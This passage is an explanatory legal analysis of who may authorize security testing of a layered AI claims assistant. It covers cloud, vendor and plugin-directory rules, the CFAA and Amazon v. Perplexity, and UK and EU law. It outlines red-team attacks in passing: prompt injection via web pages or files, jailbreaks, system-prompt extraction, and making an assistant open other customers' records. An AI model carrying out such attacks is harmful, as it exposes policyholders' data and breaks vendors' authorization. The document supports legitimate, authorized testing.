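Microsoft lets testers go further into the shared parts of its cloud than AWS does in a customer's own penetration test. Its rules of engagement allow a tester to try to break out of a shared container, which keeps one customer's program separate from others running alongside it. This includes containers in Azure Functions, where a software company might run a small tool for its assistant. A tester who succeeds must stop at once and report it. No customer could give that permission, because the barrier around the container belongs to Microsoft.

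Other limits apply no matter who has agreed to the test. Microsoft forbids denial-of-service testing, which tries to overwhelm a system, and the use of credentials that aren't the tester's own, including publicly leaked passwords. Customers who want to simulate a flood of traffic must use one of several approved companies. AWS similarly lets approved partners run these simulations for customers without asking AWS each time.

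The rules also vary by country. On its page for Azure in China, Microsoft first says that customers don't need advance approval, then says that getting approval is critical and requires at least seven days' notice. The first statement matches the page for the rest of the world, so it is probably a leftover, and a tester in China should ask for approval.

Google's position is less clear. According to its *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers need not contact Google before a penetration test of their own infrastructure, as long as the test affects only their own projects and they follow Google's acceptable use policy. But that policy forbids testing Google's services for vulnerabilities unless the customer's agreement expressly permits it. The two rules are consistent if a customer's own programs don't count as Google's services, which seems to be the intent. The FAQ is undated and still refers to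 G Suite, a name Google dropped in 2020, so a customer with a lot at stake should rely on its contract instead.

Google's FAQ also includes an early example of a layered product, Cloud Dataprep. It looked like one of Google's own tools, but another company, Trifacta, operated and secured it. Customers had to accept a separate set of permissions before Dataprep could read their project data, but those permissions did not give the customers' testers access to Trifacta's service.

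### A boundary drawn around web addresses

AWS has built the older model of authority into an automated penetration tester called Security Agent. Before a test starts, the customer must prove it owns the target's domain by adding a code to the domain's DNS records or to the site itself. AWS then blocks the tool from sending requests anywhere the customer has not listed. A customer that has permission to test a site but cannot complete the ownership check can ask AWS for manual verification.

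Most websites depend on outside services, for example to log people in or take payments. AWS's *Create a penetration test* gives Okta and Stripe as examples. The customer can list such services as accessible, and AWS's testing tool will then use them to log in and move around the site, but won't attack them.

With an ordinary website, this mostly confines the attack to the site being tested, because the tool chooses which addresses to contact. It would work less well for the claims assistant. The software company could prove that it owns the assistant's address, but a hostile message sent there could still trigger requests to the other companies' servers. AWS's block applies to requests from its own tool and would not stop those the assistant sends.

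AWS makes the customer responsible for having proper authorization for "all systems that may be affected" by the test. It also recommends testing on a version of the product that the public isn't using yet. That protects real policyholders, but if that version connects to the vendor's live servers, the software company still needs the vendor's agreement.

### What business-software vendors permit

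A plugin vendor can authorize attacks on its own service, within the rules of the cloud it rents. Vendors that publish testing rules tend to follow the cloud companies' approach.

Microsoft is also a plugin vendor. If the insurer kept its customer records in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, Microsoft's rules of engagement would apply to testing there. A tester could open two trial accounts, invent a policyholder in each, and try to get the assistant to carry data from one to the other. The rules forbid automated testing that generates significant traffic, which an attack model left running overnight could do. It is also unclear whether a tester should ask for approval first. The rules don't mention approval, but Microsoft says its 2017 decision to drop it applies to Azure and no other Microsoft cloud service.

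Smaller vendors add their own steps. Spryker, which sells software for online commerce, encourages customers to test before going live and after major updates. In *Penetration testing*, the company asks for a completed request form and at least seven working days' notice, and reminds customers that AWS's policy also applies. Spryker's firewall may block the test, so a tester may need to ask the company to let the traffic through. OnePlan, which sells planning software, lets customers test only their own assets on its shared machines. Its rules open with almost the same wording as Microsoft's.

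These rules all address the vendor's customers, and the software company may not be one. If the insurer is the customer, the vendor's permission goes to the insurer, which must then extend it to the software company and its hired tester. If the software company holds the account, it can deal with the vendor directly, but the records in the account still belong to the insurer.

### Does listing a plugin invite anyone to test it?

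Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories where vendors can list plugins for other people to use. Suppose the insurer's own staff use Claude at work and connect it to the customer records through a connector the vendor has listed in Anthropic's directory. Does offering the connector to the public also give the public permission to attack it?

Anthropic's directory terms almost certainly don't authorize an application owner to test a vendor's connector. Every vendor that submits a connector authorizes Anthropic to review and test it, including for security flaws, but the terms give no such right to users, application owners or their testers. The vendor must also give Anthropic a test account with sample data. That account would be very useful to a red team, but its stated purpose is to let Anthropic check that the software works.

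Another clause requires vendors to maintain a way of receiving vulnerability reports from Anthropic "and from third parties", and to investigate them with reasonable care. Accepting these reports does not imply permission to attack the product, since people also come across flaws in ordinary use. The same terms name Anthropic when they grant permission to test, so it is hard to argue that the vendor meant to include everyone. The clause does at least ensure that a tester can contact the vendor to ask for permission.

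Anthropic's own right to test covers the vendor's "Software", which includes connectors built as MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking models to outside tools, and an MCP server is the program that passes the model's requests to the vendor's service. The terms don't make clear whether permission to test that program extends to the database behind it. Anthropic generally requires a vendor to own or control every address that its software connects to. A vendor that complies can at least authorize tests of those systems itself, although its cloud company's rules still apply.

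OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) similarly distinguish using an app from testing it. Developers let users "access and use" an app to retrieve information or take action on the developer's service, while OpenAI may "review or test" the app. A user who attacks the app can therefore hardly claim that "use" includes testing.

Vendors also have money at stake. They must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims relating to their apps, and Anthropic against claims arising from users' interactions with their software. If a tester's attack on a connector exposed other people's records and those people sued Anthropic, the vendor might have to pay. A vendor would therefore want to know about a test beforehand, and might well refuse it.

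This matters more because a listing does not mean that anyone has tested the connector thoroughly. Anthropic warns that even its "verified" label is not a security audit. The listing process also offers no obvious chance to negotiate wider testing rights, because Anthropic lists connectors on standard terms and does not require an individual agreement.

The software company can allow more testing if it builds the connector itself. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes custom apps that OpenAI does not vet and whose MCP server the customer or a trusted partner hosts and controls. A software company that runs such a server on its own machines can let testers attack the server without asking OpenAI, but attacking the vendor's database behind it still requires the vendor's permission.

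### What connecting an account authorizes

When a policyholder or an employee connects an account to an AI product, they usually see a screen asking for permission. Most of these screens use a standard called OAuth. The user logs in on the vendor's own site, so the AI product never receives their password. The vendor lists the permissions the product has requested, such as reading files or changing a calendar. If the user agrees, the vendor issues a token, a kind of limited key that the product can present later.

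When a user approves the listed permissions and the vendor issues a key, neither has agreed to let a tester find out whether the key gives access to anything else. The user has agreed only to let the product act within those permissions. OpenAI describes its own version of this process as designed so that each user can grant access only to their own data. The vendor has agreed to answer requests that stay within the listed permissions.

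In ChatGPT, the user's agreement is mostly with OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a user who enables an app authorizes OpenAI to send data to the outside service, which handles the data under its own terms. OpenAI tells users to review those terms before enabling an app. If the vendor's terms forbid security testing, the user cannot waive that ban by clicking "allow".

A business can consent to more than an individual can. An administrator at the insurer may be able to connect all of the company's files through a single privileged login, which OpenAI supports for some apps. The insurer can then let the assistant read any of those files. But the insurer still has no authority over the vendor's machines or over other insurers whose records may be stored on them, just as an AWS customer can give permission only for its own account.

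The user's consent is most persuasive when an attack stays inside the user's own account. Suppose a tester logs in as an invented policyholder and puts a hostile instruction in that policyholder's file, and the assistant then changes the policyholder's phone number. The vendor's server has received a valid request, with a valid token, to change a record that the account holder was entitled to change. The vendor would find it hard to show any harm, although its terms might still forbid the test.

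The tester is testing whether the assistant will stay inside the account. If the assistant opens a stranger's file, the test has reached data that neither the account holder nor the software company could authorize anyone to access. The tester can stop immediately and report it, as AWS's and Microsoft's testing rules require, but by then the access has already happened, and only the vendor could have authorized it on its own servers.

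## When does United States law treat a test as unauthorized?

The first legal concern for a tester who reaches a stranger's file is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits unauthorized access to a "protected computer," which includes any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce and so almost certainly every server behind the claims assistant. Offenders face criminal penalties, and their victims can sue them.

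Congress never defined "without authorization", so judges have had to interpret it in cases about a police database, two social networks and, in 2026, an AI shopping assistant.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose the tester gets the claims assistant to open another policyholder's file, and the plugin vendor sues. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out what a plaintiff in this kind of case must show:

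- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
- the defendant had no authorization, or exceeded it;
- the defendant thereby obtained information from a protected computer;
- the loss to one or more people came to at least $5,000 within a year.

A test can reach the $5,000 threshold even if the tester changes nothing. The statute counts the reasonable cost of responding to an incident, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service is down. A vendor that finds strange requests in its logs may hire outside investigators, whose bill could pass $5,000 within days. A tester who immediately tells the vendor what happened could save it much of that expense.

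Damage to a vendor's reputation is harder to count as loss, because the Supreme Court has read the definition of loss as focused on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A vendor that lost customers because the tester published the flaw would probably have trouble counting the lost business.

The threshold gives no protection against prosecution, because federal prosecutors can charge the basic offense without proving any loss.

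### How courts decide what is off limits

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant did not violate the CFAA when he took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from an off-limits part of a computer, such as a restricted file or database. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. A person who looks at permitted information for a bad purpose does not exceed authorized access.

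A tester who logs in as an invented policyholder and opens that policyholder's own file therefore doesn't exceed authorized access just because they hope to break the product. Good motives also don't excuse opening a restricted file.

The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical or whether a contract can also close one. This matters if the software company gave the claims assistant a login that can read every file. No technical barrier on the vendor's server would then protect the neighbor's record, and only a contract or a policy would put that record off limits.

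In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The company had its users' permission to send messages through their Facebook accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the ruling means that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have agreed to that access. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A tester should therefore take a letter from the plugin vendor telling them to stop testing much more seriously than a general ban on testing in the vendor's terms.

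In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization. That helps a tester who only reads what the search company's tool can find on the open web. But when the case returned to the lower court, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

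A red team that creates fake profiles for invented customers without permission from the company that runs the accounts could be in breach of contract, even if creating them isn't hacking.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. It includes an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find running shoes on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity's machines sent no direct requests to Amazon. The Assistant could not log in to an Amazon account by itself.

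Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the browser's requests with a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and then, in November 2025, sued under the CFAA and a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

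On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. A central question, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), was whether the user's consent was enough or the website operator's terms controlled. Judge Chesney sided with the operator, finding strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The appeals court put her order on hold on March 16, a day before it was due to take effect.

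Her reasoning would have hurt researchers who study platforms through volunteers' accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argued in a brief to the appeals court that journalists and researchers often depend on users who volunteer to give their tools access.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to address how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the three-judge panel that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, and probably not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

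The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it couldn't commit the offense. The court therefore had to decide which person or company had used the Assistant to enter Amazon's system.

Amazon had argued that Perplexity's instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Following *Van Buren*, the court treated access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The user's browser had entered Amazon's servers, but in the court's view Perplexity's servers had not done so by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

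The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* without overruling it, although it too involved an outside company acting through users' accounts after the platform had objected. They reasoned that the earlier court had spent most of its analysis on authorization and had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favor of the defendant. Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for using an AI browser, and the judges doubted that Congress intended that.

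Amazon's claim under California's CDAFA failed for a similar reason. That law covers people who access a computer without permission or cause someone else's computer to be accessed, and it defines access more broadly than the CFAA does. Even so, the judges again concluded that the user was the person who had accessed Amazon's computers or caused the access.

### What the ruling left undecided

The court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, and it did not rule on tort claims. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court also did not need to address the $5,000 loss requirement, and that it left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

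The ruling also came early in the case, when Amazon only had to show that it was likely to win. A trial could produce different facts, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow the ruling.

The judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service for users. Amazon had acknowledged that Perplexity was not a party to those terms, according to PPC Land. Amazon's own customers are therefore the most obvious targets of a contract claim. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asks in a comment on the article whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against those customers too. That question is more pressing after the ruling, because the judges identified the customers as the people who accessed Amazon's computers.

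On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Amazon argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which AI agents enter their systems. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

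Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by data from Perplexity's own servers. If the disputed statement concerns which machines contacted Amazon, the accusation could undermine the finding on which the ruling rests.

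The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, from its store. Muse's users saw a popup message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon didn't need a court's permission to block Muse, and a plugin vendor could similarly block a red team it objects to.

### Who accessed the plugin vendor's server?

The claims assistant differs from Comet because the software company's server, not the tester's computer, contacts the plugin vendor. The Ninth Circuit has not ruled on this arrangement, so applying its reasoning here is an inference.

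| | Perplexity's Assistant | The claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the task | The user | The tester |
| What works out the next step | Perplexity's servers | The model, on the reseller's machines |
| Whose computer contacts the outside company | The user's | The software company's |
| Whose login opens the records | The user's | Usually the software company's |

The Comet user asked for the task and owned the computer that contacted Amazon. The judges could rely on both facts when they said that the user had accessed the site. With the claims assistant, the tester makes the request, but the software company's server makes the contact, so a court would have to decide whether making the request or owning the computer matters more.

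If the connection matters more, the software company accessed the vendor's server. Ropes & Gray warns that a court may reach a different result when an AI agent contacts another company's servers directly rather than through the user's device. The software company would then need authorization, but it already has the vendor's permission to look up policyholders' records. If its login covers every file, it could argue under *Van Buren* that no file was off limits. The tester would have a good defense to the claim concerning the vendor's server because the tester never accessed it.

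If the person matters more, the tester accessed the vendor's server and used the claims assistant as a tool. This reading fits both the court's statement that an AI agent is a tool and the ordinary meaning of hacking. Someone who tricks a company's website into returning its customer database has broken in, even though the company's own server fetched the data. Under this reading, the vendor's permission to the software company would help the tester only if it covered the test.

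The second reading seems more likely to prevail when a tester deliberately tries to reach somebody else's file, because a court would be reluctant to let attackers avoid the CFAA by sending their requests through another company's server. The first reading is more plausible when the tester stays within an invented policyholder's record, where the vendor would also struggle to identify anything that was off limits.

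The reseller and the model provider look safer because, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, neither would have accessed the vendor's server. The reseller's machines take in text and return instructions for what to do next, which is roughly what Perplexity's servers did. The model provider may have no machine involved.

Intent also matters, because the CFAA covers only intentional access. Suppose a tester tries to get a rude answer from the assistant, and the model unexpectedly requests a customer's record. The tester intended to use the chat window but probably did not intend to enter the vendor's database. That would be harder to argue if the test plan listed the database as a target. A plan that clearly excludes the database would help the tester but leave an important part of the product untested.

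The question is harder still when a tester puts a hostile instruction on a web page. A policyholder might ask about storm claims, and the assistant might read the page and then open the wrong file. The tester intended that result, but the request came from the policyholder, who didn't. The tester couldn't safely rely on someone else having sent the request, since a separate federal statute makes people criminally responsible for offenses they willfully cause others to commit.

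Another part of the CFAA covers people who knowingly send commands and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization, even if they don't access it. Under the statute, damage includes impairing the integrity of data, so an attack that changes a real policyholder's phone number might qualify, whichever company's server made the change.

California's statute is also less favorable to the tester. A person can violate it by knowingly causing a computer to be accessed without permission, and a tester whose prompt makes the software company's server open a forbidden file seems to do this. A tester who avoids liability under the CFAA because the software company made the connection could still be liable under state law. The California law also has no $5,000 minimum for a private suit.

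All these arguments become less useful once the vendor has told the tester and the software company to stop. *Power Ventures* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit, and the software company's server connects directly to the vendor's, whereas Perplexity's did not connect directly to Amazon's. The insurer's consent might not be enough, just as the consent of Facebook's users was not enough in *Power Ventures*.

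### What the ruling changes for toolmakers

The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, says that CFAA risk often comes up when it advises developers who only make tools for others to use. The ruling should reassure some of them, because a company that writes attack software for customers to run on their own computers resembles Perplexity, at least if the company's own servers never contact the target. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also says the ruling may give AI developers some protection.

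A red-teaming service that sends hostile prompts from its own servers is in a weaker position, because it makes the connection itself. Either the customer or the service could therefore be responsible for access by the same attack software, depending on where it runs. Where it runs does not settle whether the access was authorized.

The Knight First Amendment Institute called the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. That is fair for tools that work through a volunteer's own account and browser, but the ruling does not give researchers permission to use them. The volunteer is still bound by the platform's terms, and the platform can still close the account.

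### Is a hostile prompt unauthorized access to the model?

The question so far has concerned records behind the model. A tester may never reach them and may only want to jailbreak the model. Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar took up the CFAA's application to attacks of this kind in their 2024 paper *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*

The tester's defense is that the model exists to take in text from strangers, so the tester was always authorized to access it, even if the prompt broke the usage policy. *Van Buren* supports this defense because it rejects liability for using permitted access in a forbidden way. So does the Ninth Circuit's view that breaking terms of use is not enough for liability.

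A provider could reply that its safeguards are themselves a gate, which the tester bypassed to obtain information the provider meant to withhold. This comparison is strongest when the information sits in a separate place that users are not allowed to open, such as another customer's conversation. It is weaker when the model writes something new, such as a nerve gas recipe, because that text was never in a restricted file or folder.

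The tester's argument therefore seems stronger for ordinary jailbreaking, and the provider's seems stronger when prompt injection exposes someone else's data. Extracting the hidden instructions that an application sends to its model falls somewhere between. The owner meant to keep them secret, but the server includes them in the model's input with the user's own words, and a tester can extract them without opening another account.

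If a provider closes a tester's account and tells the tester to stay away, opening a new account under another name starts to resemble the conduct in *Power Ventures*. Even if the tester could plausibly call the first prompt only a breach of contract, that argument would be much harder to make about the second account.

A provider may be quick to describe hostile prompting as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI responded to the New York Times's copyright suit by alleging that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". The Times had submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI said producing them had taken tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms. The Times replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

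OpenAI made this allegation in its motion to dismiss much of the Times's case, not in a CFAA claim of its own. Even on OpenAI's account, the newspaper had mainly repeated and manipulated requests to a service it could already use, which sounds more like a breach of terms than unauthorized access. But a researcher with less money than the Times might well stop work after receiving a letter that accused them of hacking.

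### What the Justice Department's policy covers

In May 2022, the US Justice Department announced a policy directing federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person had to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. They also had to use the findings primarily to improve the safety of that kind of device or service, or of its users. Someone who found a flaw and demanded money to keep quiet would not qualify.

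The policy covers a tester who checks whether the claims assistant leaks files. It less clearly covers one who checks whether the assistant treats some policyholders unfairly, because an unfair answer may not involve a security flaw. AI red teams do both kinds of testing, sometimes on the same day.

It also limited charges in cases that don't qualify as good-faith research. Prosecutors were to charge access "without authorization" only if nobody with the authority to permit the access had done so and the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. For charges of exceeding authorized access, they were to look for a division created by code or configuration, rather than by a contract or set of terms. This gives testers more protection from federal charges than *Van Buren* does, because the Supreme Court left open whether limits in contracts or terms count.

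A tester hired by the software company might honestly believe that the company could permit access to the vendor's records. Under the policy, that belief would help the tester only as far as it concerned the facts. A tester who knew that the vendor owned the server and had never agreed to the access would have less of an excuse.

The policy can't stop a vendor from suing a tester. Congress gave victims the right to sue under the CFAA, and the Justice Department can't take that right away by instructing its own lawyers. The Department also has no power over state prosecutors, who enforce computer-crime and other state laws. In the Iowa courthouse case, the testers went to jail on state burglary charges, which a federal policy on computer research would not have prevented.

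The department can also revise the policy without Congress, so a tester planning a long project should check the current wording. A defendant cannot enforce the policy in court. It gives testers some reason to expect restraint from federal prosecutors, but it is a weaker reason to skip asking the vendor for permission.

### Breaking digital locks

A test could separately violate Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The section can apply even if the tester copies nothing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office.

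In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in AI systems. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian did not grant it. The office concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their online platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 would not remove them.

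If a provider closes a tester's account because it dislikes the prompts, section 1201 is not the barrier to the research. But the office did not declare all AI testing lawful, and a tester who defeats encryption or a login check may still face a claim.

The Librarian did renew an exemption for good-faith security research. It covers work on a device that the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer system with authorization from its owner or operator. It might therefore cover a tester attacking software on their own laptop. To test the plugin vendor's server, they would need permission from the server's owner or operator, and the software company is neither. The exemption also provides no defense under the CFAA. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

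### What new state AI laws add

States have begun to regulate the largest AI developers, but these laws do little to protect people who test AI products. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills in seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io found no bill that created a new offense or liability for researchers, and none with a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized research that uses a frontier model.

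The bills mostly require large developers to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Disclose.io expects the bills to affect testers indirectly. It infers that a developer that must document how it will prevent cyberattacks has another reason to make its model refuse anything that looks like hacking, including a request from a penetration tester with a signed contract. It acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

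The bills concern disasters. A Michigan bill sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California and several other states use more than 50 deaths or injuries, or the same amount of damage. A test of an insurance chatbot will come nowhere near either threshold. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will restrict the capabilities that could contribute to such a disaster before anyone approaches the threshold. That is plausible, though it is hard to tell how many refusals would come from the laws and how many from a developer's existing caution.

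The Michigan bill would require developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and it does not distinguish attackers from authorized testers. California's law instead concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. A test in which a person directs each step would fall outside that description, but an automated test left to run overnight might not.

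Connecticut's law comes closest to addressing authorization. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the authorization granted, that impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system. An authorized test is not a cyberattack under this definition. Disclose.io recommends the wording to other states, but notes that the wording does not prohibit developers from treating an authorized test as misuse.

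The definition would also leave a problem for the claims assistant. If the software company approved a test but the plugin vendor did not, an attack that altered the vendor's records could still count as access without authorization. Reading a neighbor's file would probably fall outside the definition because it leaves the file and the server intact, though the policyholder whose medical details the tester read might still consider the access unauthorized.

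## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union authorize tests?

Congress never defined "access," so the Ninth Circuit had to work out who "accessed" Amazon's computers. The British Parliament defined it in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, under which a person secures access to data "by causing a computer to perform any function" that alters, copies, uses or outputs it. Suppose a tester in London types a prompt, and the software company's server then fetches a neighbor's file from the plugin vendor. The tester has caused a computer to output the data, so it hardly matters whose machine made the connection. A British court would focus on whether the tester had consent and, if not, whether they knew they lacked it.

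### Whose consent counts in Britain

Consent can come from "any person" entitled to control the kind of access the tester uses. For a layered product, one such person's consent is therefore enough, even if other people are also entitled to control that access.

The plugin vendor is almost certainly entitled to decide who may see the policyholders' files, since it runs the server that holds them. The insurer may well be too, because it decides which employees and suppliers can open its records. If so, the insurer could authorize a tester to read those records, and a vendor that objected would have only a claim for breach of contract. The software company can use the login it was given, but that doesn't entitle it to decide who else may see the files.

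The Act has a separate rule for acts that might damage a computer or its data, which requires consent from someone who "has responsibility for the computer" and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done. That describes the vendor much better than the insurer, so a tester could have valid consent to read the insurer's records but doubtful consent to try crashing the database that holds them.

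The leading case on the scope of consent concerns an American Express employee who could open any customer's account but was only allowed to open those assigned to her. She opened others and passed on the details, which her associates used for fraud. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this access was unauthorized because her permission covered only particular accounts, even though the computer would show her the rest. *Van Buren* left open the argument that no file is off limits if the software company's login opens all of them, but under the British ruling that argument gives a tester little help.

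British law gives more protection to a tester who has been misled. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the offense only if they know at the time that the access is unauthorized. If the software company falsely warrants that the plugin vendor has agreed to a test, a tester who honestly believes the warranty does not commit the offense. A tester who had read a ban on testing in the vendor's terms would find it hard to use that defense.

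A tester's good motives are no defense. In 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated through a tsunami appeal's website, then worried that the site was a fraud and ran a simple test on it. The site was genuine, and a London court convicted him in 2005 and fined him £400.

Hostile prompts are harder to classify. Every prompt counts as access because it causes the model, which is a program, to run. The provider has consented to people using the model. In the American Express case, the Lords treated viewing, copying and altering data as different kinds of access. On that approach, a jailbreak is the same kind of access as an ordinary question, which favors the tester.

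A provider would probably cite a 2006 case about a teenager who flooded his former employer with emails. The High Court held that a company with a mail server consents to ordinary email, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. The provider could argue that it likewise consents to ordinary prompts but not to disruptive ones. But the teenager's offense involved impairing a computer, and a model that produces off-topic text, or even instructions for making nerve gas, is still working. The case fits much better if a tester sends so many prompts that the assistant stops responding to policyholders.

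A test that obtains real policyholders' files may also need the insurer's consent. Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offense to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent of the controller, the organization that decides how the data is used. For the claims assistant, that is the insurer. The vendor's consent could satisfy the Computer Misuse Act and still leave the tester at risk of prosecution under the Data Protection Act, although the data protection offense has a public-interest defense.

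### Owners of part of a system

Each EU country has its own computer crime laws, but *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum rules for all of them except Denmark. The directive requires these countries to criminalize intentional access "without right". Access is without right if neither the owner nor "another right holder of the system or of part of it" has authorized it, or if national law does not permit it.

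The directive probably lets each company authorize access only to its own part of the claims assistant. Its preamble describes authorized testing as work for a company that wants to test "the strength of its security system", which suggests the company's own system and not its supplier's. A literal reading could allow more. The directive's definition of an information system includes a group of connected devices, so the whole assistant could count as one system with several owners. The software company, as a right holder of part of that system, could then authorize access to all of it. The drafters can't have intended this, since any supplier could then authorize access to every other supplier's servers.

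The directive only requires countries to criminalize access that infringes a security measure, and it lets them exempt minor cases. A password on the vendor's database is plainly a security measure, but it is less clear whether a model's training not to open the wrong file counts as one. The preamble also says that breaking terms of service should not, by itself, lead to criminal liability. Someone who only jailbreaks a model they are allowed to use should therefore be fairly safe from prosecution.

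But preambles don't bind courts as articles do, and countries can go further than the minimum. A German case shows how much risk remains. A freelance programmer was investigating a fault for an online retailer that used software from the company Modern Solution. He found a plain-text password in the software. The password opened a database on Modern Solution's server that also held data on other retailers' customers. The exposure affected about 700,000 people. A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November.

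The retailer had asked the programmer to investigate but didn't own the server. The tester of the claims assistant would be in much the same position if the software company's login turned out to give access to other insurers' records.

### Research without the owner's consent

The directive's definition leaves room for a country to permit actions that an owner has not authorized. According to a report on the directive in the Cyber Policy Portal, the phrase "without right" is meant to exempt people who act with the owner's authorization or as national law permits. The directive's preamble encourages countries to provide legal ways to detect and report security gaps.

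Belgium introduced such a rule in 2023, and it is now part of the country's cybersecurity law of April 2024. Portugal added one to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in November 2024, and the British government is working on a proposal. The British entry in the table relies on people briefed on the plans, as reported in Recorded Future News' *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

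| | What the tester may do | Whom the tester must tell | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw | The responsible organization and the national cybersecurity center, within 24 hours, with a full report within 72 | No intent to defraud or harm, and no publication without the center's agreement |
| Portugal | Only what is necessary, without disrupting services, changing data, phishing or stealing passwords | The system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, immediately | No gain beyond normal professional pay, and deletion of any data within 10 days of the fix |
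| Germany (2024 draft) | Only what is necessary to find a flaw | The operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency | An intention to report the flaw when carrying out the test |
| Britain (reported plans) | Scan systems that face the internet, and stop on finding a flaw | Not reported | British nationality, a particular accreditation, and doing the work in person |

The Belgian and Portuguese laws come closest to replacing the owner's consent. A researcher who found that the claims assistant leaks files could meet the Belgian conditions without asking the insurer, the software company or the plugin vendor beforehand. But these laws protect researchers from criminal punishment, and a company can still enforce its contract. The owner also doesn't have to provide a login or keep the researcher's account open. Belgium requires a written agreement before anyone tests the systems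 of certain bodies, such as the police and the intelligence services.

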